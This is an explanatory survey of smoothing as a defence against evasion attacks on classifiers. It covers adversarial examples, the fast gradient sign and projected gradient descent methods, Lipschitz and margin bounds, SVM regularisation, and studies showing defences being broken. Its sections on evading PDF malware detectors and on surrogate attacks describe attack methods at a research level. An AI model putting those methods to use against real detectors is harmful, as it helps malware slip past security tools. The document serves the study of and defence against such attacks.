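# Smoothing a classifier as an early defence against evasion attacks

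## Evasion attacks and what it means for a classifier to be smooth

Smoothing a classifier means making its output vary more gently as its input varies. It is one of the older defences against evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier mislabels it. For instance, a spammer misspells the words typical of spam and adds words common in legitimate messages until the filter lets the message through. Smoothing is meant to prevent a tiny change to an input from changing the classifier's answer.

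A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "legitimate". The correct mapping from inputs to labels is called the target function. Nobody knows how to write it as code, which is why Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, describe most modern machine learning as applied function approximation. Training fits a function to labelled examples. This learned function agrees with the target function on most inputs but not all, because there may be too few examples, the family of available functions may be too narrow, or the fitting may be imperfect.

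Most classifiers choose a label by computing a score, which is a continuous number, and comparing it with a threshold. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) treat a file as legitimate if its score is below zero and as malicious otherwise. With more than two labels, the classifier computes a score for each and picks the highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the chosen label changes. The learned boundary only roughly follows the boundary of the target function. The classifier mislabels inputs in the regions where the two differ, and an evasion attack moves an input into such a region.

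Philipp Petersen and Jakob Zech's textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines an input x′ as an adversarial example to x if it lies within a chosen small distance of x, the target function gives both the same label, and the learned function labels x correctly but x′ wrongly. The condition on the target function excludes changes that alter the correct label. If someone paints a yield symbol over a stop sign, the correct label changes, so a classifier that answers "yield" has made no mistake.

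A classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary data and still be vulnerable to evasion. Petersen and Zech construct a case in which every natural input lies on one line through a larger space, and the true label depends only on which side of the origin the input falls. A learned boundary that crosses the line at the origin but runs almost parallel to it separates the natural inputs perfectly. Yet a short step off the line carries an input across the learned boundary without changing its true label. No test on natural inputs would reveal this, because they all lie on the line. More generally, they prove that for linear classifiers, a correctly labelled input has an adversarial example whenever it lies closer to the learned boundary than to the true one.

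### How an attacker searches

In an evasion attack, the learned function is fixed and the attacker searches near a given input. Corrupting the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a defence against one need not help against the other.

The success of the search depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and parameters, so they can compute anything the classifier computes. A black-box attacker knows neither and at best can submit inputs and see the labels. Biggio and colleagues also consider an attacker in between, who knows the input features and the type of classifier but not the trained model. This attacker can collect similar data, label it with the target classifier's outputs if these are available, train a surrogate on it and attack the surrogate instead.

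The surrogate works because different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in half and trained a network on each half. They then altered test digits to fool one network, changing pixels by an average of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These digits fooled the other network 43% of the time, while random noise of the same size caused errors 2.7% of the time.

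An attacker also works within a budget, since an unlimited change could turn any input into any other. A norm measures the size of the change:

- The ℓ0 "norm" counts how many features differ, which suits a spammer who can afford to alter only so many words.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The ℓ∞ or max norm is the largest change to any single feature. It suits images, where a limit on it keeps every pixel close to its original value.

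Zhao calls the set of inputs within such a budget a threat model and warns that it does not fully capture which inputs a person would find similar. It is useful because it defines the attacker's power in a form that others can reproduce.

The attacker uses the input gradient to choose how to change the input within the budget. This gradient gives the rate at which a score or loss changes with each feature, where the loss is a measure of the model's error. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters to reduce the loss, while the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to increase it.

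The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, does this in a single step. It treats the loss near x as a straight-line function of the input. Under a max-norm budget of ε, each feature can move by up to ε regardless of the others, so the best choice is to move every feature by the full ε, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

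x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct label. Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

An invisible change to the input can have a large effect on a linear score because the small effects of changing each feature add up. Suppose the score has n features whose weights have average absolute value m. An attack that moves every feature by ε, each in the direction that helps the attack, shifts the score by ε·m·n, so the shift grows with the number of features. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.01, the shift is 100m, the same as moving a single feature of average weight by 100.

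Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with ε = 0.25. A simple linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits, and a maxout network, then among the strongest types of neural network, mislabelled 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. A shift of 0.25 is plainly visible, but the digits are close to pure black and white and people can still read them. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled a photograph.

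Taking many small steps requires more computation but usually finds better changes, because the attacker recomputes the gradient along the way. Biggio and colleagues change a malicious sample step by step to lower its score, moving it back to the edge of the budget whenever it goes outside. They aim for the lowest score they can reach rather than stopping just past the threshold, since a defender could undo a narrow success by moving the threshold a little. Their descent sometimes stalled in flat regions far from any training data, so they added a term that draws the sample towards known legitimate ones.

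Projected gradient descent, the later version for neural networks, repeats the sign step in the same way, often from several random starting points because, as Zhao stresses, one failed attack is not evidence of robustness. The search may have been too weak, or the defence may have caused gradient masking, where the input gradients no longer help an attacker but misclassified inputs still exist.

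### Three properties that share a name

In work on evasion, "smooth" covers at least three things. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) call it "a broad, vague, catch all term" in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*.

In one sense, a classifier is smooth if its input gradients are small at the data points. Training can encourage this by penalizing the size of the gradient at or near each training example. The penalty acts only where the data are. For example, the function tanh(50x) is almost perfectly flat at x = 0.5 but has a slope of 50 at x = 0, so a penalty at 0.5 would be close to zero even though the function is steep elsewhere.

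A classifier can also be smooth in the sense of having a small Lipschitz constant. A score s has Lipschitz constant K if |s(x₁) − s(x₂)| ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair of inputs, whether or not either resembles real data. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) loosely describes this as a bound on the slope, meaning that if the input changes by ε, the output changes by at most Kε.

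Bounding each layer of a neural network separately and multiplying the bounds gives a valid K, but it can be enormous. Szegedy and colleagues computed the layer bounds for AlexNet, an image network with eight trained layers, and found values between 2.75 and 11. Their product is about 790,000, before counting the normalisation layers. This is only an upper bound, and the network's real slope near a typical image may be far lower. They note that a small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not imply that they exist. Requiring a small constant everywhere also has a drawback, according to Rosca and colleagues, because it restricts the function in parts of the input space where there are no data, and natural images fill only a tiny fraction of that space.

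The remaining sense of smoothness concerns labels rather than scores. A classifier is smooth in this sense if its decision boundary creates no thin pockets of the wrong class, meaning small regions with the wrong label surrounded by inputs with the right one. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in general as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an input would seldom hit.

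A constant function passes all three tests because it has no slope and no boundary, but it is useless as a classifier. Smoothness is therefore useful only in a function that still gets the labels right.

### A pocket in one dimension

An example with a single input feature shows how much these properties can differ. Let the true label be negative below 0 and positive above it. The learned function gives the same labels, except between 0.89 and 0.91, where it outputs negative. An attacker with a positive input at 0.88 needs to move it by little more than 0.01 to get the wrong label, although the true boundary is 0.88 away.

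Suppose the training data include points at 0.8 and 1.0, and the score is high and flat at both. The input gradient is already zero at these points, so penalizing it there does not remove the pocket between them, where the label changes. Limiting the slope everywhere could rule out the pocket, but only if the score at the training points is also kept above some minimum, because the margin and the slope limit together determine the distance within which the label cannot change.

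Dividing the score by 100 makes the function much smoother as measured by its slope, because every input gradient and the Lipschitz constant become a hundred times smaller. But the classifier is no harder to evade. The sign of the score doesn't change at any input, so every label stays the same and the pocket is exactly as wide as before. The fast gradient sign method even takes the same step, since it uses only the sign of the gradient.

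Averaging the labels does remove the pocket. This method adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input many times, labels each noisy copy with the original classifier, and returns the majority label. At the pocket's centre, 0.9, a copy stays inside the pocket only if the noise moves it by less than 0.01, a tenth of a standard deviation, which happens about 8% of the time. The other 92% of the votes are positive, so the majority label is correct. The pocket's share of the votes is highest at its centre, so nearby inputs are also labelled correctly. The vote splits evenly at 0, so the correct boundary stays there.

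The share of positive votes is a smooth score whose slope never exceeds about 4 per unit of input. Later proofs for noise averaging relied on bounds of this kind. However, with this much noise, averaging flips the label at the centre of any isolated interval narrower than about 0.135, whether that label was right or wrong.

Real classifiers may not fail in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues moved images along the direction chosen by their method and found that the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes. They concluded that adversarial examples fill broad, contiguous regions and do not occur "in fine pockets". One of their experiments also suggests that smoothness alone does not make a classifier robust. They trained a linear classifier, whose score has the same slope everywhere and whose boundary is flat, to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99%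 of digits altered with ε = 0.25.

In one dimension, a broad error corresponds to a learned boundary at 0.3 when the true boundary is at 0. Averaging over noise leaves the learned boundary at 0.3, so a positive input at 0.31 can still evade the classifier by moving slightly more than 0.01.

Random noise rarely uncovers either kind of error, which may be why the errors were first pictured as pockets. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to their digits, which made them hardly readable, and a network still labelled 51% of them correctly, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 brought its accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random changes raise the score about as often as they lower it, so they largely cancel, whereas an attacker makes every feature push the score the same way. A region of errors can be wide in the direction of the gradient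 and still occupy a very small share of the directions that noise might take.

Smoothing was nevertheless an attractive first measure. It suits most vision problems, because an imperceptible change to a picture does not change what the picture shows. Most forms of smoothing are applied during training, as an extra penalty or a constraint on the parameters, so the finished classifier runs as it did before and needs no separate detector. Rosca and colleagues observe that familiar techniques such as weight decay, dropout and early stopping already encourage smoother functions. Practitioners valued these techniques for improving accuracy on new data, and a defender could hope that they would also improve security.

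Smoothing also does not require a model of any particular attack. Adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels, depends on the method that generates them. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot note that a model that resists the fast gradient sign method may still be fooled by a slower and more thorough search. Before that fast method existed, generating each example also required an optimisation that took too much computation to repeat throughout training. A smoothness penalty needs only a choice of norm, and a sufficiently small Lipschitz bound would protect against every search procedure. Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalising each layer's bound in their 2013 paper describing adversarial examples in deep networks, though the benefit they suggested was better generalisation.

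## Why smoothness should help, and the first evidence from kernel classifiers

How much protection a gentle slope gives depends on the margin, the gap between the score of the chosen class and that of the runner-up. Let m be the margin at an input x. Keep the class chosen at x fixed, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of its lead over the best other class. A change δ to the input can reduce this lead by at most L · ‖δ‖, so

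lead at x + δ ≥ m − L · ‖δ‖.

The label stays the same as long as the lead is positive, so no change smaller than m/L can alter it, whatever search method the attacker uses. The bound also applies to wrong labels, so it guarantees stability but not correctness.

With a margin of 2 and a slope limit of 10, the label is safe against changes smaller than 0.2. Halving the limit to 5 doubles this distance to 0.4, but only if the margin remains 2. If the margin also halves, the distance stays at 0.2, and if training cuts the margin to 0.5, the distance falls to 0.1 even though the function is smoother. A penalty on the slope alone can leave the distance unchanged, because the easiest way to reduce every slope is to multiply all the scores by a small number, which shrinks the margin by the same factor.

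A single L for the whole input space can also make the bound far too pessimistic. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a version that uses only the slope near x. On the straight path from x to x + δ, the lead over another class falls by at most the length of the path times the steepest slope along it. They pick a radius R, find the steepest slope within R of x, and divide the margin by that slope. The guaranteed distance is the smaller of the result and R, because the calculation only covers points within R. They choose the R that gives the largest guarantee.

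The score tanh(50x), thresholded at zero, shows the difference between the global and local bounds. At x = 0.5 the score is almost exactly 1, and the boundary is 0.5 away. The slope reaches 50 at the boundary, so the global bound guarantees a safe distance of only 1/50 = 0.02. The local bound guarantees about 0.455, because the function is nearly flat until close to the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko expect any good robust classifier to have this shape, roughly constant within each class with sharp transitions between classes. In their experiments, the local slope limits were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. Researchers later built networks with a limited Lipschitz constant to compute a useful m/L directly.

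### Linear classifiers and the attacker's norm

For a linear classifier the slope is the same everywhere, and the bound becomes exact. Let the score be s(x) = w · x + b, where w holds the feature weights. A change δ shifts the score by w · δ. The largest shift that a change of size 1 can produce is the dual norm of the weights:

‖w‖\* = the maximum of w · z over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ 1.

To reach the boundary, the attacker must shift the score by |s(x)|, which takes a change of size at least |s(x)| / ‖w‖\*. A change of this size is enough in the most effective direction, so |s(x)| / ‖w‖\* is the distance to the boundary.

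The dual norm depends on how the attacker's budget is defined. If the budget limits straight-line distance, the dual norm is the ordinary length of w. If it limits the largest change to any feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is why the effect of many tiny changes grows with the number of features. If it limits the total size of the changes (the ℓ1 norm), the attacker does best to change only the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is that absolute weight.

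Consider two linear classifiers with 100 features, each giving some input a score of 10. One puts a weight of 10 on a single feature and ignores the rest, while the other gives every feature a weight of 1. Their weight vectors have the same length.

| Attacker's budget | Distance to boundary, one weight of 10 | Distance to boundary, 100 weights of 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | 1 | 1 |
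| Total change (ℓ1) | 1 | 10 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 1 | 0.1 |

Spreading the weights makes the classifier ten times harder to evade for a spammer who can change only a few words, but ten times easier for an attacker who can adjust every feature slightly.

### Regularisation as training against input changes

Support vector machines, or SVMs, control both the margin and the slope. A linear SVM chooses w and b to minimise

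c · ‖w‖ + Σ max(1 − yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b), 0),

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class of training example xᵢ. The sum is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example whose score is on the correct side and at least 1 in size. It pushes scores away from zero, while the first term, the regularisation, keeps the weights small.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the same penalty is equivalent to training against worst-case changes to the inputs. Suppose an adversary can move each training example xᵢ by some δᵢ, as long as the sizes of the moves add up to at most c. Choosing w and b to minimise the worst hinge loss the adversary can cause, without regularisation, gives the same classifier as minimising the ordinary hinge loss plus c · ‖w‖\*.

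Moving example i raises its loss by at most ‖w‖\* · ‖δᵢ‖, so the whole budget raises the total loss by at most c · ‖w‖\*. The adversary can reach this maximum by using the entire budget on one misclassified example, whose loss is already positive and so rises throughout the move. An example well on the correct side could move some distance and still have zero loss. The theorem therefore assumes that no linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, which guarantees that a misclassified example exists.

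The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than protection against evasion because all the training examples share a single budget, c. With 1,000 examples and c = 10, each can move by only 0.01 on average, while a real attacker can change every malicious input by the full c. Letting each training example move by c could require a penalty 1,000 times as large, which Xu and colleagues consider overly conservative for ordinary noise. The theorem also concerns the loss on training data and gives no safe distance around a new input.

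Many SVMs draw curved boundaries by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The score is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. Such a classifier is linear in a different space, into which the kernel implicitly maps the inputs. The Gaussian, or RBF, kernel is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), so a larger γ makes similarity fall off faster with distance and usually makes the score less smooth.

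Xu and colleagues extend their theorem to kernel classifiers, but the adversary then moves points in the mapped space. The Gaussian kernel also makes distinct training points separable there, so the penalty becomes only an upper limit on the worst loss. Xu and colleagues relate the two spaces through the distance between mapped inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, two inputs that are d apart in the original space are √(2 − 2exp(−γd²)) apart in the mapped space. This distance is never more than √(2γ) · d, so the score's slope cannot exceed √(2γ) times the length of the weight vector in the mapped space.

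A defender can therefore try to smooth a Gaussian SVM by lowering γ or by penalising the weights more heavily. But lowering γ widens the kernel, which makes nearby examples of different classes look alike, so the SVM may need larger weights to tell them apart. A kernel can also be too narrow. Xu and colleagues consider the extreme case, a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. An SVM with this kernel gives every unseen input the same label.

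### Evading a detector of malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues tested their gradient-descent attack on SVMs and small neural networks. The attack lowers

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where g is the classifier's score and the sum runs over n samples that the classifier labels legitimate. The sum estimates how densely such samples lie around x, h sets how far each one's influence reaches, and λ sets how strongly the attack favours dense regions. Setting λ to zero leaves only the score.

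They first illustrated the effect of this density term on a linear SVM that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Without it, the attack soon turned a 3 into an image that the SVM labelled 7 but that hardly looked like one. With the term weighted at λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

The main experiment used 500 malicious PDF files from a collection called Contagio and 500 harmless ones from the web. Each of about 100 features counted how often a particular keyword occurred in the file's structure, up to a cap of 100. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since deleting an object can corrupt a PDF. Biggio and colleagues split the files five times into equal training and test sets and allowed up to 50 additions per file. They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of harmless files and measured how many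 malicious files it missed.

An attacker with perfect knowledge used the trained classifier itself, while one with limited knowledge trained a surrogate on 100 other files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on. Labelling these files with the target's outputs or with their true labels gave similar results. Without the density term, the attacker with limited knowledge did only slightly worse than the one with perfect knowledge.

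Linear SVMs almost always missed malicious files after 5 to 10 additions. The attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next. The strength of regularisation made no difference. The distance formula for linear classifiers suggests a possible reason. The budget was the total number of additions, so the largest weights mattered most, but an ordinary SVM penalises the length of the whole weight vector.

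Gaussian SVMs were harder to evade, and the neural networks seemed much harder. But the networks' scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so for most malicious files the plain attack stopped after a few steps. With λ = 500, the density term gave the attack a direction to follow across the flat regions, and evasion became much more successful. The term also helped the attack on a Gaussian SVM with γ = 1 but slowed it on linear SVMs, whose gradient already led straight to the boundary. Much of the networks' apparent robustness was thus an early example of gradient masking.

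The countermeasures that Biggio and colleagues suggest target the shape of the legitimate region more than the slope. A classifier could enclose the known legitimate files tightly, so that attackers would have to imitate them closely, which may be impossible for a file that must still carry a working exploit. Training could encourage this by penalising "blind spots", areas with little data that the classifier labels legitimate. Defenders could also model the distribution of attacks or add generated attacks to the training set. Biggio and colleagues think these measures would probably cause more false alarms.

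### Matching the classifier to the attack

In *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (2016), Russu, Demontis and colleagues argued that defenders could make SVMs harder to evade by choosing the regularisation and kernel to suit the expected attack. Russu developed the argument and tested it further in *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017).

For linear classifiers, the choice of penalty follows from the dual norms. If the attacker will make large changes to a few features, training should penalise the largest weight, which spreads the weights evenly. The ordinary SVM penalty is right for an attacker who will make small changes to many features, measured by straight-line distance.

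Russu tested both on handwritten digits, treating 9s as malicious and 8s as legitimate. In one example, an attack altered a few pixels of a 9 by up to 3,000 grey levels in total. The ordinary SVM scored the altered digit at −0.216, below the threshold of zero, and missed it, while the SVM with evenly spread weights scored it at 0.112 and detected it. When the attack spread its changes over many pixels, the ordinary SVM detected the digit with a score of 0.213, but the evenly weighted SVM scored it at −0.163 and missed it. Over the whole test set, each penalty did best against the attack it matched. Evenly spread weights also worked better against spam in which the attacker altered a few words.

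Evenly spread weights require the classifier to use almost every feature, which uses a lot of a small device's resources. Russu therefore combined the penalty on the largest weight with one on the sum of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. On PDF malware, the combined penalty set 69% of the weights to zero, and the classifier remained reasonably secure.

For curved boundaries, Russu recommends a kernel based on the attacker's measure of distance: the Gaussian kernel for changes spread over many features, and the Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₁), for changes to a few. Russu also recommends a smaller γ because it gives a smoother score. The supporting argument limits how far the score can fall when an input moves, but its derivation has gaps. It applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which don't satisfy it. For example, two steps of length 1 in the same direction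 cover a squared distance of 4, not 2. The derivation also ignores that the inequality reverses for training examples with negative weights. And a limit on the fall is not enough by itself to justify a smaller γ, because changing γ also changes the starting score.

The kernel experiment gives only indirect support for smoothing. Russu trained three Laplacian SVMs on 5,000 PDF files and attacked them with up to 100 changes per file. One was standard, another penalized errors on malicious and legitimate files differently, and the third used a different γ for each class. Both modified versions resisted better than the standard one, and unequal penalties helped more than unequal γ. Russu chose their settings by simulating attacks on training data, so the test shows what tuning against a known attack can achieve but does not isolate the effect of a smoother kernel.

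### When a less smooth kernel resists better

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, varied γ directly and found the opposite of what the advice to lower it would predict. They trained Gaussian SVMs on pairs of handwritten digits and on spam, then followed the gradient for up to 30 steps. The results for 3s and 4s from MNIST were typical:

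| γ | 3s mislabelled as 4 after the attack | 4s mislabelled as 3 after the attack | Accuracy on unaltered digits |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 0.025 | 94.5% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 0.035 | 76.0% | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 53.4% | 82.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.125 | 14.8% | 11.8% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 1.6% | 99.8% |

The last row also used much stronger regularisation, but Han and Rubinstein found that regularisation mattered far less than γ. The attack always succeeded against linear SVMs. On the spam data, raising γ from 0.2 to 100 cut the share of spam that evaded the filter from 41.8% to 13.3%, while accuracy stayed between 91% and 93%. The pattern for digits persisted when Han and Rubinstein limited both the total change and the change to any one pixel.

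Their explanation is that a narrow kernel leaves flat gaps between the classes. In these gaps, an input can become less similar to its own class without becoming more similar to the other. The gradient there may vanish or point away from the boundary.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one class has a single training point at 0 and the other has one at 1, with class scores exp(−γx²) and exp(−γ(x − 1)²). The boundary is at 0.5 for every γ, so an input at −0.1 is always 0.6 away from it. The attack moves in whichever direction lowers the first score minus the second. With γ = 1, the slope of this difference at −0.1 is about −0.46, so the attack moves right and reaches the boundary. With γ = 100, the slope is about +7.4, so the attack moves left. Both scores then shrink towards zero, but the first stays larger, so the label never changes even though the boundary was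 just as close to the starting point.

Han and Rubinstein also designed an attack that avoids this trap by lowering the quotient of the top two class scores instead of the top score alone. In the example, the quotient is exp(γ(1 − 2x)), which falls steadily as x increases, so the attack moves right whatever γ is. Against SVMs with γ = 0.5 that recognised all ten MNIST digits, the quotient attack succeeded every time, while following the gradient of the top score had succeeded about 24% of the time. The quotient attack needed an average total pixel change of about 18, compared with about 20 against linear SVMs, so the narrow kernel did not make this attack harder.

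The quotient attack did less well on USPS, another digit dataset, where it raised success from 38.2% to 71.2%. There the second-highest score was always negative, and lowering the quotient did not reliably bring the two scores together. The attack does not work on two-class SVMs, because one score is the negative of the other and the quotient never changes. The low success rates in the table therefore come only from the plain gradient attack, and some of the resistance they show may be real. Han and Rubinstein say they are not suggesting that a larger γ makes a classifier robust.

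Russu's advice on choosing γ conflicts with Han and Rubinstein's results, but the two concern different quantities. Russu's argument is about how much the score can change when the input moves, while Han and Rubinstein measured how often one search method found a misclassified input within 30 steps. The search can fail at a large γ even when the boundary is just as close, and a small γ can reduce the slope without increasing the distance to the boundary if the margin shrinks too. Measuring how the distance to the nearest misclassified input changes with γ would settle the choice, but neither experiment did this.

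Attacks prepared on a surrogate offer a partial check because they don't use the target's gradients, so they can't get stuck in its flat regions. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) studied these attacks on digits, faces and Android malware, with targets that included linear and Gaussian SVMs and neural networks. For nonlinear models, each search was also started from a second point, near a sample of the opposite class, to avoid poor local solutions. Targets with smaller input gradients, for example because of stronger regularisation, tended to be less vulnerable. In a smaller test on face images with a single target network, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) also found that adversarial examples transferred better where the target's input gradient was larger.

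These findings support smoothing more directly than the success rate of a gradient attack on the smoothed model does. But comparing gradients across targets requires putting their scores on a common scale, because rescaling a target's scores changes its gradients without changing any of its predicted labels.

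## Penalising a network's sensitivity to its input

The slope of a deep network depends on how all its layers of weights combine, and it changes from one input to the next. Penalising the size of the weights, which directly controls the slope of a linear SVM, therefore controls a deep network's slope only loosely. So researchers tried measuring the slope at the training examples and adding it to the training loss. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, were among the first to do this as a defence, though they began by trying to clean the altered inputs.

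### From cleaning inputs to contractive networks

Gu and Rigazio trained four small networks on MNIST digits and attacked each by searching for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They set no upper limit on the change and tuned the search until the network mislabelled at least 99% of the altered digits. Because the success rate was near 100% by design, the informative result is the average distortion, which measures how much the attack had to change the pixels.

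To clean the inputs, they trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, to turn altered digits back into the originals and leave ordinary digits alone. Placed in front of a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, it cut the error on existing adversarial examples from 99.9% to 2.3%. The same autoencoder cut the error of a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole image, from 100% to 7.7% on examples made for that network. Even an autoencoder trained only to remove Gaussian noise cut the 100-unit network's error to 5.0%.

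But an autoencoder followed by a classifier is a longer network, and an attacker who knows both parts can compute gradients through both. Gu and Rigazio did so and found that the combination was easier to fool than the classifier alone. The average distortion needed to fool the network fell from 0.084 to 0.049 for the 100-unit network and from 0.095 to 0.038 for the convolutional one. They suggested that the autoencoder had more blind spots because it had learned to clean digits without information about the classification task. They concluded that the whole network should learn to resist input changes as part of its normal training.

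Their proposal, the deep contractive network, adds a penalty on the Jacobian, a table of slopes with one entry for each pair of output and input. If y is the network's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty, training would ideally minimise

loss + λ · ‖∂y/∂x‖.

Computing this for a deep network was expensive, so Gu and Rigazio penalised each layer separately:

loss + Σⱼ λⱼ · ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖,

where hⱼ is the output of layer j and h₀ is the input. As with Lipschitz bounds, multiplying the layers' slopes gives a limit on the network's slope, so shrinking each of them lowers that limit. The approximation can also penalise harmless behaviour. If one layer amplifies a feature tenfold and the next ignores it, the output doesn't depend on that feature at all, yet the layer-by-layer penalty still charges for the amplification. Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that their version limits what the network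 can represent.

| Network | Error on unaltered digits, without and with penalty | Average distortion, without and with penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8%, 2.3% | 0.084, 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6%, 2.0% | 0.087, 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based | 2.0%, 2.0% | 0.098, 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9%, 1.2% | 0.095, 0.106 |

With the penalty, the attacker had to make changes 8% to 27% larger, but the attack still succeeded every time. The gain was smallest on the two networks that were already hardest to attack. The penalty was also barely more effective than a much simpler training method. When Gu and Rigazio added Gaussian noise to the input and hidden layers of the 200-unit network during training, the distortion reached 0.099, and the error on unaltered digits was 2.0%, the same as with the penalty.

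### Why training on noise penalises the slope

The similar results are no coincidence, because training on slightly noisy inputs approximates a penalty on the Jacobian. Take a network f with one input and one output, trained to minimise the squared error (f(x) − y)². Add noise ν to the input, with mean 0 and variance σ². If the noise is small, f(x + ν) is close to f(x) + f′(x)ν, and the squared error becomes

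(f(x) − y)² + 2(f(x) − y)f′(x)ν + f′(x)²ν².

The middle term averages to zero over many draws of the noise, and ν² averages to σ². The average error is therefore about

(f(x) − y)² + σ² · f′(x)².

With many inputs and outputs, f′(x)² becomes the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) gives the corresponding penalty for noise added at hidden layers. This penalty grows with the output's sensitivity to each of those layers.

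This calculation leaves out the curvature of f, which contributes a further σ²(f(x) − y)f″(x). That term is of the same order in σ as the penalty and can be arbitrarily negative, so it would be a poor choice to minimise directly. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the penalty nevertheless reduces to first derivatives in training, because a network that fits well outputs the average y for each x, so its errors f(x) − y average to zero at each x.

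Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) shows that, for a general loss L, noise adds σ²/2 times the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input. With cross-entropy, this sum equals the squared length of the input gradient on average if the predicted probabilities match the true class frequencies. Noise training then acts roughly like a penalty of (σ²/2) · ‖∇ₓL‖₂².

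The penalty is small compared with the increase in loss an attacker can cause. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, as MNIST digits do, and every entry of the loss gradient has size 0.01. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 0.0004 to the average loss. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction adds about 0.78, roughly 2,000 times as much, mainly because random shifts largely cancel.

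### Noise with bounded activations

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) nevertheless proposed noise as a defence in its own right. They argued that adversarial training strengthens a model in only one direction per example, whereas noise covers many directions with almost no extra computation. They expected Gaussian noise in particular to train the network to lower its confidence gradually as an input moves away from the training data. They made ten copies of each training image and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

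Zantedeschi and colleagues combined the noise with a change to the network's units. A standard unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged, so a small disturbance can grow from layer to layer. They capped each unit's output at 1 and derived a limit on how far the outputs can move. This limit depends on neither the learned weights nor the size of the input change. It follows from capped outputs lying between 0 and 1, and it does not rule out a tiny input change flipping the label.

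On MNIST, a fast gradient sign perturbation was increased in small steps until the label changed. The perturbation needed, as a fraction of the image's norm, rose from 0.202 for an ordinary network to 0.440 with noise training and 0.471 with both noise training and capped units. The average size of the loss gradient at the test images fell from 0.061 to 0.024 with noise training alone but rose to 0.075 when capped units were added, so the network that looked hardest to fool was less smooth at those images than the ordinary one.

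The results on CIFAR-10 were mixed even before anyone attacked the defended networks more thoroughly. Zantedeschi and colleagues made adversarial examples on a separate, undefended network and tested each defended network on them. Noise training raised accuracy from 51.6% to 60.0% on one-step examples. But on examples from DeepFool, an iterative attack that looks for the smallest change that will fool the network, it lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 76.8%, and adding capped units lowered it to 75.0%.

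Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence from its description and applied their existing attack without modification. The attack searches for the smallest change, measured by straight-line distance, that raises the logit of a chosen wrong class above all the others. Zantedeschi and colleagues had also reported accuracy against this attack, but on examples made for a different, undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the attack directly on the defended networks, it succeeded on each of 1,000 test images.

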